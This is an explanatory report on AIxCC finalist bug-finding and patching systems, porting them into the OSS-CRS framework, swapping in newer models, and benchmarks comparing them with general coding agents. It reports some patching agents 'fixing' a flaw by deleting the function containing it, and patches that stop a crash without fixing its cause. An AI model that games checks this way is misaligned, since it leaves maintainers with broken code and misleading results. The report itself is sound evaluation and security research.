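Theori tailored RoboDuck's prompts to the behavior of particular models. It found that Claude models could follow long lists of rules, so it added a rule whenever an agent kept making the same mistake. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes kept working after it had enough information, so RoboDuck sends the message "please terminate now" when a conversation gets too long. About a third of RoboDuck's agents also force the model to call a tool at every step, because some smaller models would otherwise make up both the call and its result. A newer model may not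 need any of these measures, and the instruction to stop could interrupt useful work.

RoboDuck's confidence scores need a provider that reveals token probabilities. They also depend on how a particular model splits its probability between "likely" and "unlikely". A new model could be better at recognising flaws but give nearly every report a score close to 1. RoboDuck would then have trouble choosing the best 20%, because it ranks the reports by score.

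Atlantis uses a fine-tuned Llama model to select code for a patching model to read. If an evaluator replaces the patching model but keeps the Llama model, the older model still selects part of the newer model's input. A poor selection could make the newer model look worse than it is.

Several systems also try models or agents in a preset order. FuzzingBrain has a list of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and moves to the next one if a model is overloaded or returns an error. That was sensible in a competition, but in a test of a new model, an older one could do some of the work without the tester noticing. Atlantis ranks its patching agents by how often they produced correct patches during development. Some agents were fast but tended to "fix" a flaw by removing the function that contained it, so Atlantis runs more careful ones first. The ranking might not hold with a different model.

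The systems also limit how much their models see and how long they work. FuzzingBrain shows its model at most 20 routes through the program to a suspicious function. RoboDuck withholds very long output from the model, including the 60 kilobytes printed by the successful crash in the FreeRDP backdoor run. Ordinary code detected that crash and stopped the agent. RoboDuck's agents also have a maximum number of turns, and its helper for source-code questions sometimes used up its turns before answering. Such limits kept costs down and stopped the models of 2025 from losing track, but a model that can work usefully for longer will run into them.

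### What a stronger model would change

The steps most likely to improve are those where the model has to reason about code, as the harder versions of the curl flaw illustrate. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3* describes the next version, in which curl alters the data it receives and expects the server to send back the altered version. One alteration flips certain bits in every byte, and another adds a number and shifts the result. Because a PoV is a file written beforehand, the model has to predict all the replies, whereas a real server could calculate each one as needed. In the hardest version, according to AIxCC, the input has to be encrypted with a key that appears in the source code and then converted to text.

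No finalist system produced a PoV for either version. Zhang and colleagues think that small errors accumulated as the models worked through the steps, and suggest giving them tools to check their calculations. A few lines of Python can do the encryption, so the failure may have had as much to do with using tools as with reasoning. A late-2026 model should be able to handle both.

Better reasoning should help with patches too. When Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents separately from the finalist systems, one patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that the colour conversion depends on. The project's tests did not cover this, so only a model or person who understood the conversion could have avoided the mistake.

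A stronger model might make other parts unnecessary. Theori writes that most of its agents could, in theory, have worked with just two general tools, one for writing files and one for running commands. It built narrower tools because the models of the time used the general ones poorly. A search for the word "main" in the Linux source code could return nine megabytes of text and fill the model's entire working memory. The forced tool calls, the reminders to stop and some of the helper agents also make up for weaknesses in the models. Buttercup's fixed sequence of subtasks might even hold back a stronger model that could find a shorter route.

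The only finalist team to have published a full redesign around newer models did not produce a simpler system, though. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It replaced the old strategies with eight specialised agents and kept OSS-Fuzz, the sanitizers and libFuzzer. The new system still gives the model one function at a time, because models given several tended to neglect some of them. It describes a flaw's location in words, because the models still made up line numbers. Stronger models released since may not have these problems, but the redesign is a reason not to assume that everything around the model is obsolete.

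Some failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. Compiling Wireshark's 47 fuzz targets takes about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some of the systems. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and for one Wireshark flaw the build took most of that time, although one of Atlantis's agents could patch the flaw in the laboratory. A flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only when the program ran the same input twice, so systems that tested each PoV once discarded correct ones. In the video decoder dav1d, only Buttercup correctly handled a flaw that a particular sanitizer could detect, even though several other systems had included that sanitizer.

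A strong model could probably fix many of these problems by reading the build error, freeing some disk space or running the input again. But Zhang and colleagues found that no team had tried using models to make this part of the system more robust. In the released code, a better model can write a correct PoV for the systemd flaw and still get no credit, because the ordinary software that checks it runs it only once.

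## What does it take to run a newer model inside one?

Most of the finalist systems don't run as downloaded, because their code still depends on cloud services that DARPA has shut down. For example, the developers' installation notes for Lacrosse, reproduced in Team Atlanta's *Lacrosse*, call for an Azure subscription and a login to the competition's own Azure organisation. The user also has to store the address and passwords of DARPA's competition server and then start three virtual machines. Anyone can rent the machines, but Lacrosse can't get its tasks without a substitute for the competition server.

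Chin and colleagues studied the code of all seven systems and found this dependence on Azure in every one. Atlantis depends on Azure the most. It calls Azure's own software while it runs, so moving it elsewhere means rewriting part of it.

Chin and colleagues also found that each team had built its own version of the same supporting services. Five systems use LiteLLM as their model gateway, but every team wrote its own code to track and limit spending and to choose a model. Every team also wrote its own code to apply a patch, rebuild the project and replay a PoV. Providers change how software must call their models, so someone who wanted to use a newer model in all seven systems would have to update each one separately.

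The remaining barrier is that the systems are hard to take apart. Atlantis has at least nine separately packaged components and Artiphishell many more, but no team gave outsiders a way to use one component without the rest. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching agents would have to rebuild one inside the other. Testing only how well a model writes patches would mean running a whole system or doing similar rebuilding work.

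Buttercup, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell can now run outside the competition's cloud, and an evaluator can directly change the model each one uses. RoboDuck, for example, reads a settings file that assigns a model to each of its agents, and Theori provides a default setting for any agent the file leaves out. But most of the original code is unmaintained. In slides from May 2026, Chin and colleagues list two of the seven codebases as active, two as archived and three as having no activity.

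### How OSS-CRS runs a system

OSS-CRS, the framework that Chin and colleagues built to get around these barriers, provides one shared version of the services that each team had written for itself. It works in three steps:

1. **Prepare.** OSS-CRS downloads a system and puts its tools into containers, which are packaged programs that run separately from everything else on the machine. The containers hold nothing about the software under test, so the operator can reuse them for any project.
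2. **Build the target.** OSS-CRS compiles the project with its OSS-Fuzz scripts. It also builds any extra versions that the system needs.
3. **Run.** OSS-CRS starts the containers and leaves them to work until the time runs out or the operator stops them. The results are PoVs and patches.

In the standard commands, the operator also names one fuzz target for each run. The version of curl in the final has 17 fuzz targets, so the operator would have to choose one or do 17 runs.

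The project must be in OSS-Fuzz format, and at first it also needed at least one fuzz target. In June 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), the developers proposed a way around the second requirement, in which a system based on Claude Code writes new fuzz targets and passes them to a bug-finding system. By November, the registry of systems that work with OSS-CRS listed three of this kind.

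Recent changes also make OSS-CRS more practical on a closed network, where an institute might test an unreleased model. OpenSSF reports that in July 2026 the developers moved all container building out of the run step and added an offline option. According to OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS Documentation*, an operator can also prepare a system on one machine, export it as a file and load it on another.

During a run, every request to a model goes through a LiteLLM gateway. Each system gets its own key, and the operator can set a dollar spending limit on it. The gateway adds up the cost of each request and rejects any that would exceed the limit. It also records which system made the request, which model answered and how many tokens it used. An evaluator can use that record to check whether the model under test did the work.

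A dollar limit is less convenient for comparing models, because $50 buys many more tokens from a cheap model than from an expensive one. An unreleased model may not have a price, so the evaluator would have to assume one or limit tokens instead.

Operators can run several systems at once and let them share what they find. Each system puts its seeds, PoVs, patches and reports of suspected flaws in its own folder, and a separate program copies them to a shared folder that the other systems can read, so the systems never communicate directly. A fuzzer from one team can start from a seed that another team's model wrote, and a patching agent can pick up a PoV as soon as it appears in the shared folder.

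The program names each file after a hash of its contents, so identical files appear only once. Two different files that trigger the same flaw still count as two, unless the operator adds a tool to sort them. OpenSSF reports that the developers added such tools from Atlantis and RoboDuck in May 2026.

Sharing helps find more flaws, but it makes a model's score harder to interpret because the model's PoV may have started from another system's seed. A newer option that starts a run with the results of earlier ones causes the same problem. An evaluator testing a single model would do better to run one system alone, with an empty folder.

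### Replacing a model by changing one line

The systems ask for models by name, and the operator decides which model answers to each name. Replacing a model can therefore be as simple as editing the gateway's settings. This simplified example follows the format in OpenSSF's *LLM Configuration Reference*, with `new-model` as a placeholder:

```yaml
# File 1: the system to run, and its limits
atlantis-multilang-wo-concolic:
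  cpuset: "4-19"        # 16 processor cores
  memory: "64G"
  llm_budget: 50        # US dollars

# File 2: the model that answers to each name
model_list:
  - model_name: claude-sonnet-4-20250514
    litellm_params:
      model: anthropic/new-model
      api_key: os.environ/ANTHROPIC_API_KEY
```

The first file starts the part of Atlantis that handles both C and Java. In the second, `model_name` is the model name that Atlantis puts in its requests, and `model` is the model that the gateway calls. Before the swap, both lines would have named Claude Sonnet 4. Now the gateway sends Atlantis's requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the new model, so Atlantis's own code doesn't have to change.

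One entry is not enough, though, because this part of Atlantis requires nine models by name, all from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before starting a run, OSS-CRS checks that all nine names are in the operator's list. OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS Architecture* notes that this check is only for availability, so it passes whichever models the names lead to.

If the evaluator replaces only Claude Sonnet 4, the other eight models still do part of the work, so the result reflects a mixture of old and new models. If the evaluator points all nine names at the new model, the new model also takes over the small jobs that Team Atlanta gave to cheap models such as GPT-4o mini. An expensive new model could then use up the $50 much sooner. Once the budget is gone, the gateway would reject further requests, but the fuzzers, which don't need a model, could continue until the end of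 the run.

Even a weak model can replace the original one. OpenSSF's *LLM Providers Through LiteLLM Proxy* gives an example that sends requests for Claude Opus 4.5 to Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters that can run on the same desktop computer as OSS-CRS. The guide's test passes if the model replies with a greeting. This confirms that the connection works, but a model that small would be unlikely to write a useful PoV.

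Anthropic subscribers can also bypass the gateway by running the Claude Code entries in OSS-CRS with their own accounts. The requests then go straight to Anthropic, so the gateway can't limit spending or record them. That may suit a developer looking for bugs, but an evaluator would lose the evidence of what the model did.

### What porting cost and what it left out

Chin and colleagues first moved three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into OSS-CRS. The part for both C and Java took about three person-days, the C part more than four, and the Java part about one. The C part took longest because it depended most on the competition's way of building projects and starting containers. A new patching system built around Claude Code took another day.

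Most of this work went into connecting Atlantis to its surroundings. The engineers wrote a description of each part, replaced the code that sent answers to DARPA, and made all the parts build projects the same way. They also moved slow preparation into the first step so operators wouldn't have to repeat it. They left the fuzzers and agents mostly unchanged.

These figures are probably low for anyone else. Several of the engineers had helped build Atlantis, and they designed OSS-CRS. An outside evaluator would first have to learn how both work. The figures also exclude any effort to improve the prompts for a newer model.

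The ported version of Atlantis lacks some of the original's components. The part that handles both C and Java and the part that handles only Java lost their concolic engines, which calculate the input needed to get past a particular check. This probably made little difference, because the engines caused trouble with many projects and contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition. The C part lost its backup fuzzers and the scheduler that divided time between fuzz targets. Losing the scheduler may matter more on a project with many fuzz targets, since the operator now has to divide the time.

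By 20 April 2026, bug-finding software from all the finalists was in OSS-CRS, according to OpenSSF. This does not mean that all seven systems were there in full. The list of registered entries that OpenSSF published in May shows how much of each one was available:

| System | Registered parts | Main parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Bug finding, crash sorting and seed selection; apparently three patching agents | Concolic engines and the other patching agents |
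| Buttercup | Seed writing | Patching agents |
| RoboDuck | Bug finding and crash sorting | Patching |
| FuzzingBrain | Bug finding | Patching |
| Artiphishell | Seven separate bug-finding tools | Patching |
| BugBuster | Seed writing and directed fuzzing | Patching agent |
| Lacrosse | Seed writing | Voting on suspected flaws, and patching |

This affects Buttercup the most, because its design depends on its patching agents and none of them was in the registry. OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* lists patching agents from Buttercup and BugBuster as planned. The registry had eight patching entries in both May and November, so these agents had probably not been added. An evaluator who wants to test a model in all of Buttercup should therefore use Trail of Bits' own version.

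Being listed in the registry also doesn't guarantee that a part works as well as it did in the competition. OpenSSF describes the entries as certified, meaning someone has checked that they follow the framework's development guide. OpenSSF reports that in early April the developers still listed "some sort of quality baseline" for new entries among their next steps.

Unlike the original releases, the registry includes five general coding agents, among them Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, each with one version for finding bugs and another for fixing them. An evaluator can give one of these agents the same project and computing budget as a finalist system. CRSBench, the developers' benchmark for comparing systems, accepts any registered entry, according to OpenSSF.

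### Why the count of flaws fell from ten to seven

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Chin and colleagues credited the ported parts of Atlantis with finding ten flaws, three of them high severity, in eight projects. In the abstract for the version presented that August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report seven flaws, one of them high severity, in six projects. They don't explain the difference in the abstract.

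Most likely, maintainers rejected or disputed some of the reports. If they accepted only three of the six reports that were still awaiting a reply in March, the total would be seven. At least two of the three high-severity flaws must have been removed from the count or given a lower rating. Chin and colleagues may instead have used stricter rules for what counts as a separate flaw, or left out projects that had not yet replied.

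By August the researchers had ported components from every finalist system, but all seven flaws reported in the abstract came from Atlantis. Chin and colleagues do not report repeating the March runs with a different model. The runs therefore tested whether the port works, and an evaluator would still have to test whether it works after the model is swapped.

### A swap that runs and a swap that works well

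A newer model can answer every request and still do worse than it should, because the system around it suits older models. Requests can also fail. Many programs send a model a temperature, a number that sets how random its output should be, but GPT-5 and other recent models don't accept this setting. If an operator redirects GPT-4o requests to GPT-5, the gateway passes the temperature on and the provider rejects the request, a failure that OpenSSF warns can be silent.

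If requests to the model fail, a system with its own fuzzers could keep running and find flaws without it. The evaluator might then report a modest score for a model that had never answered. Refusals by a hosted model could have a similar effect. The simplest precaution is to check the gateway's records for failed requests. OSS-CRS also has a dashboard that shows the cost of model use during a run, and a cost near zero would be a clear warning.

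RoboDuck's filter needs token probabilities, which are harder to replace if the provider doesn't reveal them. The evaluator could keep an older model for the filter, but that model would then determine which reports reached the new one. To avoid this, the evaluator could ask the new model to write down a score, but would then have to change the code and check again how well the scores separate real flaws from false alarms.

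Theori explains that RoboDuck writes PoVs by giving each suspected flaw to Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 at the same time, then stopping the other two as soon as one produces a crash. If the evaluator replaces only one of these models, an older model may finish first on the easy flaws and get the credit. Replacing all three gives the new model three attempts at each flaw, at three times the cost, and loses any benefit of using different models. Either arrangement is acceptable, but they would give different scores, so an evaluator should report which one they used.

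Retired models cause less obvious trouble. When a provider withdraws a model, the operator can keep the system running by aliasing the old name to a new model. If the operator overlooks a name, RoboDuck might continue with two PoV writers instead of three, while FuzzingBrain would move on to the next model in its list. Both would still produce results, so the evaluator might not notice the change.

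Even a general coding agent needs some care when switching to a newer model. The Claude Code patching entry in OSS-CRS has five settings for model names, including one for the helper agents that Claude Code starts for smaller tasks. If an evaluator changes only the main setting, another model could do part of the work.

Updating the prompts is the largest job, because no error message shows that a prompt is out of date. Theori wrote the version of RoboDuck that competed in the final between August 2024 and June 2025, and most of its patch generator dates from the middle of 2024. Finding out whether the model-specific rules in its prompts limit a newer model requires removing or rewriting some of them and running the system again, which could easily take longer than the few days that porting took.

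Limits on time and turns need the same attention. They are often easy to raise, but raising them costs money, and a fair comparison with an older model requires giving both the same limits. OSS-CRS adds limits of its own. Its developers tried searching for bugs both inside and outside the framework. According to OpenSSF, they found that as of July 2026, unlike an agent free to look through many projects, it could not carry knowledge from one project to another, resume an earlier search where it had stopped, or choose its own targets. A strong model that noticed a dangerous pattern in one library could not look for it in the next. OSS-CRS has since added an option to reuse the results of earlier runs, which partly solves the problem of resuming.

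An untuned system may also favour one developer's models over another's. According to AIxCC, the three models that Atlantis used most in the final were all from OpenAI (o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3). If a new OpenAI model beat a new Claude model inside Atlantis, part of the difference might come from prompts that Team Atlanta had adjusted to OpenAI's models. Artiphishell relied mostly on Claude models, so running the same comparison there would be a useful check.

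RoboDuck's log viewer could make some of this tuning cheaper. It can save an agent's exact state just before any request to a model, and Theori recommends using these saved states to experiment with difficult cases. If a new model fails to write a PoV, an evaluator could go back to the request where the model went wrong, change the prompt or the model, and continue from there without paying to repeat the whole run.

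## Do the systems still help when the model is newer?

Nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same complete finalist system with both 2025 models and newer ones, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons. The evidence on patching is fairly clear, because three of the systems did worse than general coding agents when both used the same 2026 model. The evidence on finding flaws is less direct, because the tests with newer models compared general agents with plain fuzzing and didn't include the finalist systems.

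### What the systems added to the models of 2025

When a finalist system missed a flaw, the competition's records rarely show whether the flaw was too hard or the system had broken down. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried simple techniques on the same 63 planted flaws under good conditions, to see which flaws a system should have found. Plain fuzzing found 34 of them, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each fuzz target. It ran only on targets that could reach a planted flaw. The researchers ran the fuzzing three times and counted a flaw if any run found it.

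The seven systems together found 22 of the remaining 29 flaws, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans. Atlantis and BugBuster had a conventional technique for delta scans, directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code. But every delta-scan flaw they found was also found by at least one system without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems' success in delta scans came mostly from the models' reasoning about the code change. If so, a newer model might find the same flaws without much of the system around it.

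For patching, the researchers tested Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of Atlantis's eight patching agents, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent received a PoV and a sanitizer report for every flaw, and had three runs. Two experts then checked the patches that passed the automatic tests. Claude Code correctly patched 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval 31, and together they covered 36 different flaws. Model use cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

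As a group, the finalist systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent could, and missed 9 that at least one agent could patch. Two of the 16 were in Mongoose, a networking library that compiles from one merged file. The sanitizer reports pointed to the original files instead, so the simpler agents repaired code that the build did not use. The 9 misses probably had little to do with ability. For example, some systems never produced a PoV for the flaw or had too many tasks waiting.

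Comparing seven systems with two agents favors the systems, though. Kim and colleagues, who built Atlantis's patching component, later calculated that Atlantis alone had found 33 of the planted flaws and patched 29. Claude Code, which did not have to find the flaws first, patched 33 for $120.

The scores from the final don't show how much the more elaborate parts of the systems contributed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Even Atlantis, which kept scoring throughout the round, silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents that had seven planted flaws. Accuracy also mattered. RoboDuck would have come second, but the judges accepted only 32% of its patches, and it lost 16 points to penalties. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system running only plain fuzzing and simple patching agents would have finished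 in the top three if it had run without breaking down.

To find out which components matter, researchers would have to remove them one at a time and measure the difference, a method called ablation. Zhang and colleagues decided against this because of the cost. Kim and colleagues did something close to it for patching. They ran Atlantis's patching component on 92 PoVs from the released challenges, using o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote patches that passed the automatic checks for 84 of them. But a single agent, MultiRetrieval, also reached 84 when given five attempts at each, and the team's five in-house agents together reached only 87. Combining agents saved time and kept the system working when one of them broke, but it hardly increased the number of flaws patched.

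Those numbers count patches that passed automatic checks, which can overstate how many are correct. In the study of the final, MultiRetrieval's patches passed such checks for 57 of the 63 flaws, but only 31 were correct. Kim and colleagues also tested RoboDuck and Buttercup on the 92 PoVs. One patched 57 and the other 16, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which system got which result.

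### Patching the same flaws with 2026 models

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the patching test with newer models. The team tried ten set-ups, which combined four general coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents were the latest versions as of February 2026 and ran with default settings. For each of the 63 flaws, each set-up received the code, a PoV and the crash log. It had up to three attempts at each patch and saw the error messages after each failure. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand.

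The best set-ups correctly fixed about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The real improvement is probably larger, because the older figure counts a flaw as fixed if any of three runs fixed it, whereas each 2026 set-up had only one run. With single runs, a difference of two or three flaws between set-ups could easily be chance.

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly increased both the number of correct patches and the share of patches that were correct, while changing the agent usually made a difference of only a few patches. A developer's own agent wasn't always the best one for its model. Copilot did better than Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and better than Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex. All four agents work in a similar way, with the model searching the code, editing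 it and reading the errors, so the test doesn't show whether a more elaborate design would matter more.

A single general agent with an early-2026 model fixed slightly more of the planted flaws than the 43 that all seven finalist systems patched together. The agent had an easier job because it started with a PoV for every flaw, while the systems had to find the flaws themselves and found 54.

The patches that only looked right are harder to compare, because the studies count them out of different totals:

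| Test | Semantically incorrect | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 53 flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks |
| MultiRetrieval with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 57 flaws with a patch that passed automatic checks |
| Ten set-ups with newer models | 20–40% | Each set-up's patches that passed automatic checks |
| Atlantis in the final | 16% | 37 patches submitted, for planted and other flaws |
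| Buttercup in the final | 21% | 24 patches submitted, for planted and other flaws |

The best agents of 2026 only matched the patching results of Atlantis and Buttercup, but they probably faced harder flaws on average. They attempted all 63, including the ones that no finalist system had found, whereas Atlantis and Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws they had already triggered.

Kim and colleagues found that only 1 of Atlantis's 28 patches for planted flaws was wrong, compared with 10 of its 14 patches for flaws that nobody had planted, which had no functional tests written for them. So on the planted flaws it found, Atlantis was more accurate than any of the 2026 agents were on the full set. This may be partly because Atlantis replays each patch against every PoV it has and asks a model to review the result, while the general agents had one PoV and the project's tests. Easier flaws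 could also explain the difference, because nobody has run Atlantis and a 2026 agent on the same flaws with the same checks.

Newer models still made some of the old mistakes. Of the 145 semantically incorrect patches that Team Atlanta examined, 55 changed what the program normally does and 38 stopped the crash without fixing its cause. In one Wireshark flaw, many agents relied on a packet length that the sender controls. Zhang and colleagues had reported the same mistake with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

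Team Atlanta also reduced these errors by collecting patches for the same flaw from several agents and having Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex choose the one most likely to be correct. The chosen patches were correct more often than the best single agent's for almost every number of candidates tried, though using more than three did not reliably help. The idea of combining different agents comes from Atlantis, so one part of the winning design still seems to help newer models. But an evaluator can use it without running Atlantis, with three ordinary agents and one extra request to choose among their patches.

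### Finding flaws with 2026 models

OpenSSF's *CRSBench* describes the main test of finding flaws with newer models. CRSBench has 315 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. According to OpenSSF, some come from AIxCC and others were written by Team Atlanta. Every entry gets 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory, $30 of model use and eight hours to find flaws. Each entry has three trials, and a flaw counts as found if the entry finds it in any of them.

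The developers compared two entries on 304 of the flaws. One was plain fuzzing with each project's own fuzzer. The other was Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and basic instructions for finding bugs. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* gives the outcome:

| Found by | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Claude Code only | 170 |
| Fuzzing only | 6 |
| Neither | 54 |

Claude Code found 244 of the flaws in CRSBench, and fuzzing found 80. Fuzzing did much worse than it had in the competition's final, where it found more than half of the flaws. One likely reason is that about three fifths of CRSBench's flaws are in Java projects, compared with just over a third of the final's, and fuzzing had also struggled with Java in the final.

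Fuzzing found six flaws that nothing else did, a small gain from adding a fuzzer to a strong agent. That count may slightly understate what fuzzing contributes, because a coding agent with a terminal can start a fuzzer itself, and Claude Code may have found some of its 244 flaws that way.

A third, hybrid entry ran the fuzzer and the agent together and let them share seeds, as several finalist systems do. The developers tried it on the flaws that had proved hardest, and it found 12 of the 54 that both the fuzzer and the agent had missed. This is the best sign in CRSBench that a fuzzer and a 2026 model can do more together than separately. But Claude Code's results varied a lot between trials. It found 80% of the flaws at least once, but only 63% of its attempts succeeded, so a few more trials of the agent alone would probably have found some of the 12 too. Without those trials for comparison,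 we can't say how much sharing seeds helped.

The developers also took 51 flaws from the AIxCC final and had five agents first find each flaw and then fix it:

| Agent and model | Found | Found and fixed | Model cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | $9.52 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | $1.73 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | $1.55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | $1.15 |
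| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | $0.91 |

The models differed far more in finding flaws than in fixing them. Four of the five fixed at least 80% of the flaws they found, but the number found ranged from 23 to 47. An evaluator comparing models would learn more from the finding stage.

### Has a general agent overtaken the systems at finding flaws?

These results suggest that a general agent with an early-2026 model is better than the 2025 systems. Claude Code found 47 of the 51 planted flaws that CRSBench took from the final's 63. Atlantis found 33 of the 63 in the final, so it can't have found more than 33 of those 51. All seven systems together found 54 of the 63, so they found between 42 and 51 of the subset. One agent with a simple prompt was therefore in the same range as seven specialised systems combined.

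Claude Code was also cheap, using about $11 of model credit per trial in the finding stage, or $33 for all three trials. Atlantis spent an average of about $555 on models for each of the final's 53 challenges.

However, the agent had several advantages, including three trials to each finalist system's one. If a single trial found the same share of the three-trial total on this subset as it did across all of CRSBench, it would have found about 37 flaws, still slightly more than 33. The seven flaws that Atlantis lost when it failed on Apache POI could have made up the difference.

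The agent also had a narrower task than the systems in the final. There, Wireshark alone had 47 fuzz targets, and a system had to build them all and divide its time between them while working on other challenges. CRSBench runs entries through OSS-CRS, whose standard commands name a single fuzz target. If that target reaches the flaw, the agent is given the right place to start. It also doesn't have to keep running for six days without human help, which was the hardest part of the competition for several teams.

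CRSBench checks patches against several variant PoVs and the project's tests, but its results do not include a manual review like the one in Team Atlanta's test. If a fifth of the 42 fixes were semantically incorrect, as with the best agents in that test, about 34 would remain. Atlantis patched 29 planted flaws in the final, so the agent would still be ahead, but by less than in the published figures.

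Training on published answers could also have helped the newer model. For the flaws from the final, the effect is probably small for Opus 4.6. In its report on the February 2026 test, which used the same model, Team Atlanta wrote that the challenge details were still being released. But some information had been public since 2025, including the curl maintainer's account of the flaws planted in curl. CRSBench also contains real flaws that developers have fixed in public, and a model may well have seen those fixes. People must now request access to CRSBench, which should slow the spread of the answers.

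The published CRSBench results include no complete finalist system, not even Atlantis, and the plain fuzzer was the only entry that represented the older techniques on their own. A smaller concern is that Team Atlanta built both Atlantis and CRSBench, but a team with a stake in its own system would have little reason to exaggerate how well an off-the-shelf agent does against it.

The CRSBench comparison is evidence that a general agent with Opus 4.6 could find more of the final's flaws in a laboratory than any single finalist system found in the competition. It doesn't show what Atlantis would find with Opus 4.6 and three undisturbed trials per flaw.

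*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), by members of the team behind FuzzingBrain, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, with even less supporting software. The model had a fuzz target and three basic tools, but could not fuzz the program used for scoring. It caused a crash in 60 of 77 challenges based on published bug reports. Any crash in the program counted, so the 60 may include flaws other than the reported ones.

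None of the three Claude models tested caused a crash in 13 of the challenges, although Sheng and colleagues had a working PoV for each of them. People or other tools had therefore already triggered flaws that a strong model with few tools could not. Those flaws would be a good place to test whether fuzzers and the other parts of a finalist system help, but the researchers did not test such a system.

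Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026. OpenSSF reported in May that the CRSBench developers had submitted a paper to ACM CCS, a computer security conference. At the end of November, the newest models in the published results were still Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Finalist systems with newer models inside

The only direct evidence about a finalist system with a 2026 model concerns patching. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck with eight set-ups based on general agents. The researchers work at the University of Maryland and tested other people's systems, but their funding included gifts from OpenAI, whose models and agent did well in the test.

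PatchBench contains 213 tasks based on real flaws in C and C++ projects. The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it so that a model couldn't just repeat the published fix. They also chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions that were active when the program crashed, so an agent that only adds a check at the crash site will usually fail.

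Every set-up received a PoV and a sanitizer report, and could spend up to $5 per task. Shen and colleagues tested each patch by running the repaired program on other inputs that trigger the same flaw. They also ran it on harmless inputs and compared its output with that of a correctly repaired version. These tests catch many semantically incorrect patches without manual review.

| Set-up | Model | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check |
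|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The fairest comparison is between OpenHands, an open-source general agent, and the two finalist systems that used the same model and budget. OpenHands solved 58% of the tasks, Buttercup 43% and RoboDuck 30%. Buttercup with GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as OpenHands with the older GPT-5, so an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only inside Buttercup would have seriously underestimated it. Atlantis solved fewer tasks than the three leading agents, even though it had a larger budget of $5 for each of its four parts.

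Shen and colleagues blame some of Atlantis's shortfall on workflows designed for weaker models. For example, one of its agents can change only a single function, and another rewrites all its patches from a fixed template on every attempt. These restrictions helped models that planned badly, but they waste a stronger model's budget and stop it from exploring the code. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's component for finding relevant code returned nothing useful, so Buttercup wrote no patch. RoboDuck ended its run if a patch failed to apply and no earlier patch was available. It also let the model give up when the model wasn't confident.

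Buttercup and RoboDuck do worse mostly because they fail to produce a patch that works at all. When RoboDuck did stop the original crash, 64% of its patches passed the remaining checks, compared with 59% for both Buttercup and OpenHands with the same model. RoboDuck's successes may have been on easier tasks, so this doesn't show that its patches were better. The figures do suggest that fixing a few faults in the software around the model could bring both systems close to the general agents, but not that either would then move clearly ahead.

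Some of the faults may also come from running the patching components outside the complete systems. Kim and colleagues warned about this in their own comparison, because a component can depend on conditions that the rest of the system normally provides. PatchBench therefore measures roughly how the systems would perform for an evaluator who changed the model but didn't spend weeks tuning them.

A bigger budget would probably not change the ranking. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 increased Codex's result by only about two percentage points. Shen and colleagues didn't repeat this test for the finalist systems, but RoboDuck used up its budget on only 2% of tasks, Buttercup on 7%, and Atlantis on 12%.

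PatchBench also gives an idea of how much memorisation could affect the other tests. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the general agents' patches for an older set of publicly known flaws were nearly the same as the developers' fixes. That share fell below 2% on PatchBench's altered code. Yet Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in about 97% of tasks on both sets. The two sets differ in other ways, but this agent doesn't seem to have needed memorised fixes to stop crashes.

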